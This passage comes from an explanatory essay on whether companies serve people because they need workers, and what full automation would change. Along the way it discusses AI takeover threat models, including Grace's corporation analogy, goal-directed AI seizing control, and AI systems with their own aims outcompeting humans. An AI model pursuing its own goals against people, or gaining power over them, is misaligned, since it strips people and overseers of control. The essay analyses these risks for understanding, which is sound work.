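# Do companies benefit society because they need human workers, and would they still if they did not?

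## What is the argument, and what problem does it answer?

A company is a legal entity that can own property, sign contracts, employ people, and sue or be sued. Companies organise much of the production in market economies, and the largest outlast and outspend almost everyone who deals with them. Their formal goal is narrow, either profit or the value of their shares, and some, such as tobacco companies, have done great harm in pursuit of it. Most people still think companies are beneficial on balance, and the usual explanations are the influence of customers, competition, law and owners. A less familiar explanation is that companies have depended on workers. Every company has needed people to make things, manage, sell and sign, and the argument is that this need has forced companies to serve people whatever their formal goals were. Machines able to do all of that work would end the need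 and, if the argument is right, the pressure to serve people that came from it.

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have stated the underlying puzzle most clearly. Quiet Babylon's blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* discusses the fear of a machine that behaves well only until it has the power to do as it likes, and argues that corporations are already something similar. Firms that maximise profit have added a lot of value to the world, but in many important cases their pursuit of profit also hurts people, and they are very good at getting what they need. The value they add is puzzling because one would not expect an agent with its own goal, real power and a record of harm to benefit the people around it.

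The computer scientist Kuipers (2012) counts corporations as intelligent agents in the full sense, artificial creatures that already share the world with people. His slides, *An Existing Ecologically Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, give the reasoning. A corporation gathers information, has goals, makes plans and acts on them, which is enough to meet a leading AI textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. It also has several advantages over a human being: it need not die, it can accumulate wealth without limit, it faces lighter punishment for serious crimes, and founding one takes far less time and work than raising a child to adulthood.

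### What a company is worth, in numbers

To judge whether such an agent does good, this report uses net social benefit, which is the total value of a company's activity to everyone affected minus its total cost to them, including harms nobody pays for. Part of this is surplus, the amount a buyer, worker or owner gains from a deal over their best alternative, called their outside option. The rest consists of externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside the deal, such as pollution.

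Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $10 each to buyers who value them at $14 each. It pays $600 to workers whose next-best option is worth $500 to them, pays $250 for other inputs, and causes $200 of pollution damage that it doesn't pay for. Buyers gain $4 a unit, or $400. Workers gain $100. The owner takes in $1,000, pays out $850 and keeps $150. If the suppliers of the other inputs break even, the net social benefit is $400 + $100 + $150 − $200 = $450.

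Now the owner replaces all the workers with machines that cost $400. Profit rises to $350, and the total becomes 400 + 350 − 200 = $550. Society as a whole is $100 better off, but the workers lose the $100 that this job was worth to them above their next-best one. The last column of the table shows what happens if the machines cost $550 instead.

| Gain or loss to | Workers at $600 | Machines at $400 | Machines at $550 |
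|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | $400 | $400 | $400 |
| Workers | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Owner | $150 | $350 | $200 |
| Neighbours (pollution) | −$200 | −$200 | −$200 |
| Net social benefit | $450 | $550 | $400 |

Wages cancel out of the total, since the workers receive whatever the owner pays. Automating therefore raises the total if the machines cost less than the $500 that the workers' time is worth elsewhere. But the owner compares the cost of the machines with the $600 wage. If the machines cost between $500 and $600, the owner gains by automating but society loses. The price of the product also cancels out, as long as buyers still buy 100 units. If competition pushed the price down from $10 to $6.50, the $350 of profit in the middle column would pass to the buyers and the total would stay at $550.

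This calculation assumes that the workers can still find other work. If every other employer automates as well, the $500 option disappears, and the workers end up $600 worse off than they started. Charging that further $500 to this one firm would cut its net benefit from $550 to $50. The charge would hardly be fair, because all the automating firms cause the loss together, and their gains would have to be counted against it. But it shows how one firm can appear to produce a large net benefit while workers in general become much worse off.

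The measured benefit can also rise without anyone having more money. Suppose the firm still pays its workers $600 while their next-best option falls from $500 to $200. Their surplus rises from $100 to $400 and the firm's net benefit from $450 to $750, but only because the workers depend more on the firm. Its owner could now cut their pay almost to $200. A large surplus can therefore mean that a job is good or that workers lack other jobs.

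So the argument from human labour has to be about who gains and what guides the company's decisions, rather than about workers being the source of the benefit. In the example, workers receive $100 of the $650 that the parties to the deals gain, and the total can go up when they leave.

The need for consent steers companies towards benefiting people. Leaving aside force and fraud, nobody whose agreement a firm needs will accept a deal that leaves them worse off than their best alternative. Buyers can keep their money, and workers can stay at home or refuse particular orders. Neighbours harmed by the firm's pollution have no such veto. If that harm rises from $200 to $700, the firm's net benefit falls to −$50, but its sales, wages and profit stay the same, so the owner would not see the change in its accounts. A company that needs many people's agreement has to leave many people better off,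 but if it replaces its workers with machines, it needs the agreement of fewer people.

Needing a function is different from needing people to perform it. A vital function is one that a company cannot operate without, such as production, management, sales or legal representation. An essential input is one without which output is zero, however much of the other inputs the company uses. If output F depends on machines K and labour L, labour is essential when F(K, 0) = 0 for every K. Selling is vital to any firm that lives on its sales, but a human salesperson is essential to it only as long as nothing else can sell. The whole argument depends on this distinction, because automation changes what can perform the functions while leaving them as vital as before.

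Kuipers describes people as "essential, but replaceable" parts of corporations, with Apple as an example. The company replaced Steve Jobs in 1985, brought him back in 1997 and carried on after his death in 2011. A company may be able to do without any particular worker, even a founder, but it still needs workers. The argument depends on this general need, which gives employees a good deal of power collectively, though little individually.

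A legal requirement can also keep a person in a post without the company needing that person in any useful sense. In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?*, Byrnes considers laws that would forbid AI systems to found or run companies. He expects people to get round them easily by having AIs make all the decisions while a person signs the paperwork. That person would formally perform a vital function, but their consent would be easy to replace because almost anyone could sign. The limiting case is the fully automated company, in which no person performs any vital function, though people may still own it or buy from it.

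### The objection from corporations

The comparison between companies and AI became a formal objection in 2022, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Grace (2022) examined the standard argument that AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk"), meaning a risk of human extinction or something comparably final. As she outlines it, the argument has three parts. First, if people build superhuman AI systems, the systems will probably be goal-directed, so that they push the world towards particular outcomes. Second, those outcomes will be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Third, a set of such systems could take control of the future from humans.

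Near the end of the essay she runs the same argument again with corporations in place of AI systems.

Corporations are likely to be goal-directed, because goal-directed behaviour is valuable. Coherence arguments give a second reason: an agent whose preferences conflict has a reason to make them consistent, and the more consistent they become, the more single-mindedly it will pursue the goals that remain. The standard argument also includes a third reason, that machine learning may produce goal-directed systems by accident. Grace concedes that a couple of parts of the argument do not apply to corporations, and this is presumably one of them, but she does not think the argument depends on them.

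The next step in the argument is that corporations will have bad goals. Useful goals that are not deadly look hard to find. Most goals give an agent some reason to want control of everything, because control helps with nearly anything. Human values are also fragile on this view, so an agent with almost the right ones could still bring about a future worth almost nothing. It seems easy, however, to find a goal that is useful for a while but deadly. Grace barely changes the text here, because the example in the AI version was already a system told to maximise company revenue. Such a system would enrich the company for a time, then gain enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that openly damage society. Even if people agreed on an acceptable goal, they know of no way to give a corporation exactly that goal.

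Finally, the corporations would win. One might destroy humanity quickly through a leap in its capabilities, or they might take over gradually, because their far greater intelligence would bring them more power and resources than people can get.

Companies cause real trouble, and the argument picks out real features of them, but hardly anyone believes the conclusion that they threaten the survival of the species. An argument that leads from true premises to a false conclusion is flawed, and Grace infers that the AI version has the same flaw. She anticipates the reply that corporations may not destroy the world because "they are made of humans so can be somewhat reined in", or because they lack the intelligence or coherence to do it. Any of these might be true, but then anyone who argues that AI is deadly must add the relevant feature to the argument and show that companies have it and AI systems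 lack it.

Grace is right to ask for the missing premise. Her argument does not prove that AI is safe, and she does not claim that it does. She ends by calling existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she cannot see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. Her description of the world as it is offers the most help in explaining what makes companies beneficial. She writes that the goals of large organisations are clearly not aligned with human goals, yet have "enough overlap that many people are broadly in favor of their existence". She does not explain where the overlap comes from, and the argument from human labour is one attempt to do so.

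People have continued to discuss the objection. AI Impacts raises it in a later list, *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, as a counterargument to the claim that competent AI agents with the wrong goals will take over, and asks for an explanation of why corporations are not an existential risk. A reader replied that none was needed, because some corporations could be such a risk if nobody kept them in check. The reader pointed to leaded petrol and Exxon's suppression of its own climate research, but admitted to having no exact mechanism for a catastrophe. Another reader, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Grace's essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, guessed that people frightened of AI might come to find large companies almost as frightening. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*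 that people who accept the comparison disagree about what follows, mostly along political lines, and that some conclude corporations should be controlled much more tightly or even abolished.

The labour argument allows that companies can cause harm. Leaded petrol, for example, was a large externality borne by people whose consent its makers never had to seek. The argument has to explain why the harm has stayed bounded and why so much benefit has come with it.

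### What separates a company from a machine with bad goals?

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that corporations and AI systems differ in how powerful they can become. A corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It consists of a fairly small number of people, who could threaten everyone else only if they worked together extremely well. In practice, they only partly share values, and poor coordination greatly limits what they achieve. Jenner and Treutlein expect that AI systems can become far more capable than any group of people. They add that economic competition might also lead to a very bad outcome in the long run, but if so, much more slowly than AI is improving.

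This answers Grace reasonably well. It supplies the missing premise, that AI can outgrow humanity and companies cannot, and explains why no company has conquered the world. But it doesn't explain why companies are useful to people, since an agent can be too weak to destroy humanity without being useful to it, as a burglar is. Jenner and Treutlein also don't argue that companies behave tolerably because they depend on workers.

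The most detailed comparison is Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. The entry argues that companies are superhuman at work that can be divided among many people, but roughly human at other work. Boeing designs far better airliners than any single engineer could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had set out to play the board game Go in 2010, it would not have played far above the level of its best player. Companies also have no advantage in speed, because a thousand employees thinking side by side think no faster than one. And a company's intelligence resides almost entirely in human brains, which it can do little to improve.

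Arbital also notes that even tobacco companies consist entirely of people, who might balk at a plan that killed them along with everyone else. Employees do not all have the same aims, and an executive who fears personal liability may give up profit for the firm. The page adds that a company is surrounded by rivals of equal size, larger alliances, governments, an opinionated public and "many necessary trade partners", all made up of people who think at the same speed and at least as well. Much of the pressure to comply falls on managers personally. If a firm had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the greatest legal risk would not get all the benefit.

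Because of these differences, the page warns against using the comparison to argue that superintelligent machines would be tolerable because companies are, or that the harm companies do shows they are the real danger and AI is a distraction from it.

Arbital never claims that companies benefit people because they need people's work, but it comes close at two points. It mentions employees who might balk, whose cooperation the company needs, and necessary trade partners, whom the company by definition cannot do without. But the worry about balking concerns extreme acts, such as turning everybody into paperclips, and does little to explain why a firm makes decent products or pays decent wages. The trade partners could be other companies.

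It is still useful to the argument, though this is easy to miss because its subject is superintelligence, not business. Several of the reassuring features on the list belong to companies only because their staff are human. A company staffed by AI systems might think faster than its rivals, add copies of its best employee overnight, improve that employee's basic design, and have nobody who would balk. Automating the staff would remove the restraints inside the company but leave those imposed by rivals, governments and the public, at least at first.

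The most direct statement of the labour reply is a short answer to an Effective Altruism Forum post, *What's the Difference between the AI Threat and the Multinational Mega Corporation?* The post asks what makes AI a bigger threat than existing nation-states and multinationals. The respondent's first reason is that states and corporations "rely on humans" and so have nothing to gain by doing away with them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can, would remove that reliance. AGIs, or people using them, might then stop caring about other humans or come to see them as an obstacle. The respondent adds that states and corporations suffer from internal factions and that a balance of power constrains them. Both of these reasons resemble points made by Jenner and Treutlein and by Arbital.

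The answer is a few sentences long, offers no evidence, and claims less than the full argument requires. Having no incentive to get rid of people doesn't imply having an incentive to serve them; a farmer has no incentive to get rid of the herd. The post it replies to also mentions a counterexample, that states and companies have enslaved and murdered millions. They did this while relying on people, and a slave plantation relied on them more heavily than most firms do now. Reliance must therefore lead to decent treatment only under some further condition, most likely that workers are free to leave.

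### The argument in premises

With that gap marked, the argument runs as follows.

1. Companies need people for vital functions.
2. This need makes companies serve people.
3. That is why companies are beneficial on balance.
4. Automation could end the need.

So if automation ends the need for human workers, companies will stop reliably benefiting society unless something else makes them do so.

Until recently, premise 1 was too obvious to argue about. Kuipers mentions it almost in passing, saying that corporations need human intelligence as a component "at least for now". Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, says it held for so long because useful cognitive work has essentially come from human brains, which made it expensive and slow to scale up. How much of the premise remains true is an empirical question, and the answer varies by function.

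People tend to conflate two mechanisms under Premise 2, bargaining and influence. In bargaining, a company that cannot do without workers must offer them something better than their best alternative, so it benefits them to that extent even if everyone in charge is indifferent to their welfare. In influence, people bring their values to the company they work for, and some of those values affect what it does. *The UFAI among us*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose title abbreviates "unfriendly AI", proposes a test for influence. In its example, Joe works for Apple, thinks it more ethical to give money to Amnesty International than to Apple, and also likes receiving money himself. If people like Joe steered their employers, companies would give large sums to charity and to their own staff.

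Companies pay their staff large sums, but we would expect that from bargaining alone. Charitable giving is better evidence of employees' influence, and it is tiny next to payrolls. So if their influence matters, it probably works more through what they decline to do than through what they persuade the company to give away. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over institutions bit by bit, use the term "implicit alignment" for an institution's tendency to serve people because it needs their participation, without anyone having designed it to.

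Premise 3 is the most ambitious of the four and the easiest to overstate. Needing workers might be one of several reasons that companies do good, or it might be the main one. The worked example counts against the stronger claim, since its buyers gain four times as much as its workers and would gain just as much from a fully automated firm. AI Impacts suggests instead that people avoid being overpowered by companies because they can judge who is trustworthy and make companies compete for their custom. Kuipers accepts premise 1 outright but does not go on to premise 3. He hopes for a social contract that would give corporations moral as well as legal duties, and expects the marketplace to sort things out only in the very long run, with heavy losses "in time and blood". If he thought that needing people already kept corporations in line, he would have less reason to ask for a new contract.

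Premise 4 is only that automation could end companies' need for human workers. It doesn't specify a date or require that workers lose every function at once.

### Today's claim and the conditional one

According to premises 1 to 3, companies now benefit people because they need people. The conclusion is a conditional claim about the future, that companies would stop benefiting people if they stopped needing them. Either claim could be true without the other, though it is easy to mistake them for the same claim in different tenses.

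Even if companies now benefit society because their need for workers restrains them, they might still do so without that need, because other restraints could replace it. Governments could tax automated firms heavily or tighten the law on what they may do, and perhaps the only reason they haven't is that they haven't needed to. The management scholar Jerry Davis makes roughly this argument in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026). He warns that AI-driven corporations without employees could exploit labour, manipulate prices and put shareholder value first, but holds that governments have the tools to prevent this if they choose to use them.

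Suppose the claim about today is false, and companies do good because they must please customers. The conditional might still hold, because most customers pay out of wages. A single firm that automates loses almost none of its buyers, since its former workers are a tiny part of its market and most will find other jobs. If all firms automate, the buyers in the worked example may still value the product at $14 but no longer have $10 to spend on it. The worry about automation therefore remains even if customers matter more than workers, because customers' power may itself depend on human work.

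Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) makes an early version of the conditional claim and extends it beyond labour to investment and corporate governance. It imagines a programmer who combines a successful machine investor with a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), a fund run by software rules instead of managers. Savers send in money and may get back more some years later, with nobody involved in between. Such a fund might beat Wall Street simply because no manager takes a fee. If labour and corporate governance are automated too, the result is what the essay calls ascended corporations, "robot companies with robot workers owned by robot capitalists", and people could become irrelevant to most economic activity.

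That scenario requires automating ownership and buying as well as labour. A fully automated company can still have human shareholders, who want dividends and object to being poisoned, and human customers, who can shop elsewhere. The labour argument supports Slate Star Codex's conclusion only with further steps that remove human owners and buyers. Even then, people with no role in the economy would not necessarily be harmed. They might be poor, or they might live comfortably on what they already own.

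How bad things would get if companies no longer needed workers is therefore a separate question. Grace, who raised the objection about corporations, has since answered it in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026). She writes that people ordinarily turn competence into influence by earning salaries and investment income, making alliances, persuading others and acting in politics. If people lost only their jobs, she expects an "excruciating upheaval" but probably not extinction. However, she thinks they would lose more than that, because machines capable enough to make people unemployable would probably also be better investors, strategists and persuaders, and if the machines had aims of their own, those aims would prevail. She sees unemployment as the most visible part of a general loss of power. The one exception she allows is if the AI systems care about people in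 the right way, in which case mass unemployment could come without ruin.

On that account, the trouble would come from machines outperforming people, and the end of human work would be more an early symptom than its cause. The labour argument would then explain the trouble less well. The backups that Davis counts on would also be less secure, because legislatures, shareholders and customers would be trying to hold companies accountable while machines also lobbied, invested and bargained better than they did.

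## How does needing people make a company serve them?

A company that cannot run without workers has to give them some reason to work there. How good a reason depends on what the company would lose without them, and their work may not benefit anyone outside the company. A company's need for workers could benefit people in three ways, which differ greatly in strength: workers can bargain over pay, refuse or expose work they object to, and spend their wages on what companies sell.

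### Bargaining

Suppose an owner and a worker together produce output worth 100. Without the owner's premises and equipment, the worker produces nothing. Without the worker, the owner could use a machine that makes the same output at a cost of c. One standard way to divide the 100 is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups share what they produce together. Each party gets its average marginal contribution, which is the amount the total rises when that party joins, averaged over every possible order of joining.

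The worker can join before or after the owner. A worker who joins first adds nothing. A worker who joins second adds c, because the owner could already make 100 − c with the machine and the two together make 100. The worker gets the average of 0 and c, which is c/2. If the machine costs 30, the worker gets 15 and the owner gets 85. If it costs 5, the worker gets 2.5. If it costs 100 or more, it is not worth using, so the owner alone makes nothing, a worker who joins second adds 100, and each gets 50.

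The same method works for any number of parties, n. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020), for example, gives the general formula: a party's share is the sum of w(C) × [v(C with the party) − v(C)] over every group C that the party could join. The value v(C) is what group C can produce, and the weight w(C) is 1 / (n × the number of groups of C's size that the party could join). With two parties, both weights are one half.

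Below the ceiling of 50, the worker's share depends only on the cost of the replacement. If the product doubled in value to 200 while the machine still cost 30, the worker would still get 15. A worker can therefore do vital work for a very profitable company and have almost no bargaining power.

Real employers don't have to follow the Shapley value. But the review *Game theory models for communication between agents* (2017) describes a 1989 result by Gul in which self-interested bargaining leads to it when little time passes between offers. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (2024) sets each employee's salary equal to her Shapley share in its model, but notes that managers or investors usually keep most of the revenue. The figures here are probably best read as a guide to what raises or lowers pay.

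Competition between workers greatly reduces each one's share. Suppose two workers want the same job. The owner and the two workers can join in six orders, and a given worker adds value in only one of them, when they join after the owner and before the rival. That worker's average contribution is c/6, a third of what a lone worker would get. Open bidding would lower pay further, because the workers could undercut each other until the pay was no better than having no job. If the two form a union and bargain as one, they again get c/2 between them.

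Now suppose two owners, each able to buy the machine, want the same worker. The worker adds c in four of the six possible orders of arrival, all except the two in which the worker arrives first, so the worker's average contribution is two thirds of c.

| Cost of the machine | One owner, one worker | Two workers, one job (average for each) | Two owners, one worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 50 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
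| 30 | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.3 |

As the number of owners grows, the worker's share approaches c but cannot exceed it, because no owner will pay more for a person than for the machine. People who say the market protects workers often mean this competition between employers. It does protect them, but only up to a limit that falls as the machine gets cheaper.

Workers who can earn money elsewhere won't accept less than that amount. Suppose a worker could earn 20 elsewhere, and the company could replace them with a machine that costs 30. The worker contributes 20 when joining before the company and 30 when joining after it, so the pay is the average, 25, which is 5 more than the worker could earn elsewhere. If the machine's cost drops below 20, the worker leaves and loses very little. Cheap machines do the most harm to people who have no other way to earn a living.

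The best-known case of a company paying more because it needed its workers is Ford's five-dollar day, a wage introduced in 1914. The moving assembly line had made the work so dull that people kept leaving. *Ford’s Five-Dollar Day*, an account by The Henry Ford museum, puts labour turnover at 370 per cent, which means the company had to fill each job nearly four times over in a year. Raff and Summers (1986), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, conclude that labour problems of this kind are the most plausible explanation for the raise. It fits efficiency wage theory, the idea that an employer can profit by paying above the going rate because people then work harder and stay longer. After the raise, people queued for jobs at Ford, and productivity and profits rose. Each worker on the line was easy to replace, but replacing all of them several times a year was so expensive that the company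 raised everyone's pay.

Evidence across whole economies is weaker. Researchers usually ask whether the labour share, the fraction of income from production that goes to workers, rises when workers have more bargaining power. *Bargain your share* (2023) surveys this work and finds no firm agreement. It cites Cauvel and Pacitti, who argue that bargaining power lies behind all the other causes of changes in the labour share. Another study in the survey found that the rate of union membership explained rather little, and a third found that labour conflicts lowered the labour share, though with only marginal statistical evidence. The disagreement may be partly because strikes and unions are poor measures of what an employer would lose without its staff. In the model in *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023), as the table would suggest, workers' power falls when many people are looking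 for jobs, and automation can weaken it further by adding to the number of job seekers.

Even where bargaining works well, it mainly moves money from owners to workers, and buyers and neighbours gain nothing. Higher pay gives workers in a cigarette factory, if anything, a stronger reason to want people to keep smoking. So bargaining explains why companies benefit their own staff, who across all companies are a large part of the public, but it cannot explain why the companies' products are any good.

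### Refusal and disclosure

Employees also know what their company is doing, and they can refuse to take part or tell outsiders. This could help even people who have no dealings with the company.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, measured how often employees expose wrongdoing. They collected 216 cases of alleged fraud from 1996 to 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, and read about 800 news items per case to find out who first revealed each one. The frauds are "alleged" because companies nearly always settle lawsuits over them without admitting anything. Management or the board revealed 64 of them. Of the other 152, employees revealed 26, or 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, came next with 14.5 per cent, followed by financial analysts, the media and industry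 regulators with 13 or 14 per cent each. Auditors revealed 10.5 per cent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator responsible for policing such fraud, revealed about 7 per cent.

Seventeen per cent may be too low, since a journalist who breaks a story may have had a secret tip from someone inside. But the sample cannot include frauds that nobody discovered, and those are the ones in which the staff kept quiet. Dyck and colleagues point out that few if any frauds can happen without several employees knowing and often helping. Because a company needs people, it has potential witnesses to fraud, but they are usually potential accomplices too.

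Speaking up also often damages an employee's career. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. The lawyer for a whistleblower at Xerox said his client would never again get a job in corporate America. Money seems to persuade some employees to speak up anyway. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes a fraud against the US government can collect 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers, and the successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, against 14 per cent in other industries. Dyck and colleagues found that neither regulation in general nor flatter hierarchies explained the gap. They also found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave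 whistleblowers in 2002 had made any difference.

These disclosures helped outsiders, mainly cheated investors and taxpayers. But employees made many of them because a statute offered a reward, so the benefit was partly due to the law.

Open refusal is rarer, and its results vary, as two cases from technology companies show. In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to get out of the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would let the contract lapse the following year, and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

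The staff stood to gain no money from this, and some gave up good jobs over it, so it is a fair example of employees' values changing a company's behaviour. It is harder to say whether the change served the public, because an elected government had commissioned the work and people disagree about whether better analysis of drone footage kills more civilians or fewer. The programme carried on with other contractors, and the change at Google did not last. In 2024 the company fired about 50 employees after sit-ins over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons from its principles.

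The staff of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had far more leverage in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its formal duty was to humanity rather than to investors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. He was back in less than a week, and most of the directors left.

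This is close to a textbook case of bargaining power, because the company was worth little without its researchers, they acted together, and they had another job waiting. They also had money at stake, since a planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and many of them expected to sell. Many may have sincerely thought that the board was wrecking a valuable organisation. But the board's job was to protect the public, and the staff overruled it without the public having any say. Whether or not the board was right to dismiss Altman, the episode shows that a company's dependence on its staff can undermine a safeguard as easily as it can act as one.

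A case from 2025 falls somewhere between the two. In September, Microsoft cut off some of its services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry. A month earlier, journalists had reported, partly from leaked documents and sources inside the company, that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees had been protesting against the company's Israeli contracts for more than a year, and Microsoft had fired several of them. The protests may have contributed to the decision, but the company acted only after the leaks reached the press.

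Google and OpenAI engineers were among the most sought-after workers in the world when they made their demands. The reasoning in the table suggests that a threat to leave should be less effective as replacements get cheaper. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) quotes Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, as expecting most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Employers have their own reasons to credit AI for layoffs, but a dozen resignations would put little pressure on a company that had just chosen to lose 4,000 people.

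### Wages as demand

It is very unlikely that Henry Ford paid five dollars a day so that his workers could afford his cars, despite the popular story. In 1913, Ford had about 14,000 workers and sold about 170,000 cars, according to figures from Tim Worstall quoted on the economics site Econlib. If every worker had bought a new car every year, they would have accounted for about 8 per cent of sales.

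A company can't recover the cost of a raise through its workers' purchases, because it pays the whole raise and earns only a margin on what they buy. Suppose a carmaker makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. If it gives its workers another $100 and they spend it all on its cars, it gets $20 back. In practice they will spend most of the money on rent and food, so most of the extra sales will go to other companies.

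Companies collectively depend on what workers spend, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model how this differs from the position of any one company. If one of ten equal firms in an industry replaces a worker who costs $100 with AI that costs $30, it saves $70. If the displaced worker makes up 30 per cent of the lost income from a new job or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, the industry loses 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 of sales. Because the firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

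The model also includes a cost of fitting AI into the work, which rises with each task automated until the firm stops automating. With these numbers and a great many firms, each firm automates twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. A monopolist would automate the most profitable amount, because it would bear the whole $35 loss. If workers spent all their earnings on the industry's products and found no other income, each replacement would destroy $100 of sales to save $70, so full automation would leave every owner poorer. Yet each of the ten firms would still gain $60 from each replacement it made, whatever the others did. Firms would therefore automate even if they foresaw the result, and a promise to hold back wouldn't stop them, since each would do better by breaking it.

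For the labour argument, this means no individual company treats its workers well to protect its sales. Companies as a group do need workers as customers, but nobody acts on the group's behalf.

Companies may not need the spending to come from workers, either. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas later relax this assumption. In the first example, owners replace all the lost demand if they spend half of the $70 saving on those products. In the harsher example, even spending the whole saving would not be enough, because the lost sales exceed it.

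A similar public dispute began in February 2026, after the research firm Citrini published a scenario in which AI raises output while demand collapses. According to Fortune (2026), Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied that this could happen only if labour income collapsed completely and owners let their own income sit idle. The economics post *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* illustrates the point with an example. If labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 per cent, the other 10 points go to owners, who either spend the money or save it, and savings pay for investment such as data centres.

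The critics' reply seems right about total demand, at least over a few years. Investment does not always rise at once to match saving, which is one reason recessions happen. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe a weakness in the system rather than a crisis already under way. But the reply also implies that companies can have enough customers without keeping people prosperous, because demand does not have to come from people who work. Companies can sell fewer family cars and more data centres while total sales stay as high as ever.

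Owners could gain from automation even if it shrank the economy. Suppose output is 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners receive 40. If the owners automate everything and keep all the new output, they gain as long as that output, minus the cost of the machines, exceeds the 40 they received before. If it were 45 after that cost, owners would be 5 better off, while workers would lose 60.

The inequality is correct, but whether it describes a loss to society depends on what happens to the workers. If a single company automates in an economy with plenty of other jobs, its staff leave and produce something worth 60 elsewhere. The total is then 45 + 60 = 105, which is more than before, so the choice that benefits the owners also benefits society. Society loses only if the workers can't find other jobs, that is, if every company automates at about the same time.

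Even then, the owners would do better to keep the workers and pay them less. People who have no other job will accept less than 60. The company makes 100 with workers and 45 without them, so the workers add 55. Splitting that evenly would give the workers 27.5 and the owners 72.5, well above the 45 they would get by automating. Being able to automate is enough to let the owners cut pay. Output would fall to 45 only if something stopped pay from dropping, such as a minimum wage or the fact that people cannot live on 27.5. The argument also assumes that the owners pay no tax on their gains to support anyone else. If the government passed 60 per cent of the new output to the former workers, owners would gain only when total output rose.

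So the 40 per cent threshold is a poor forecast of how much the economy would shrink. It is better evidence of how far the owners' interests can diverge from everyone else's once workers have no alternative employer. Most of that divergence would lower pay before it lowered output.

### Employers who need workers and keep them by force

For most of history, a large share of workers could not refuse to work, unlike the workers discussed so far, and their employers needed them badly. This is the most serious objection to the idea that need makes companies serve people, because these employers treated workers cruelly as a result of needing them.

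In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) considers a country with more good land than people can farm. A peasant can clear a plot and keep everything it yields, so a landowner who wants to hire that peasant must pay at least as much, and then has nothing left over. A class of landowners who do no work therefore cannot support itself by hiring free workers. Giving them legal title to all the land does not help them much, because they will bid against one another for the few available workers until wages reach nearly the full value of the work. Taking away the peasants' right to move stops the bidding and lets landowners keep everything the peasants produce beyond what they need to survive.

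If a peasant family produces 100 a year and can live on 40, tying it to the estate is worth 60 a year to the landowner. If labour were plentiful and free workers earned close to 40 anyway, tying the family down would be worth almost nothing. Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work can exist together, but not all three.

His main example is Russia. Moscow fought long wars from the late fifteenth century and paid its soldiers in land, which was useless to them without people to farm it. Meanwhile, peasants were leaving the central regions for the newly conquered and more fertile Volga basin, and landowners competed fiercely for those who stayed. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and serfs a hundred years later. As late as the nineteenth century, Russian writers showed a landowner's standing by the number of male peasants he owned and seldom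 mentioned the size of his estate.

These peasants were in a strong bargaining position until the state took away their ability to use it. Labour was scarce, employers were competing for it and no machine could replace it, so by the reasoning in the bargaining table they should have done very well.

Domar's hypothesis takes the government's behaviour as given, which he acknowledged was a weakness. Scarce labour makes serfdom profitable, but landowners also need a state willing to enforce it. The Black Death made labour scarce in England after it arrived in 1348, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar admitted that his hypothesis did little to explain this and suggested that English landowners were too divided to press for serfdom. The historian Michael Postan argued that scarcity instead freed the serfs by giving them vacant farms and town workshops to go to. Robert Brenner, another historian,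 argued that scarcity did not determine whether serfdom survived, since after the plague it declined in western Europe but grew harsher in the east.

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects. An employer first chooses how much force to acquire. This force, called "guns" in the model, can include armed guards, courts that favor the employer, or control of workers' identity papers. The employer then offers a job with a reward if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets their normal outside option, u, minus the harm the employer can inflict, g, so force works by making refusal worse for the worker.

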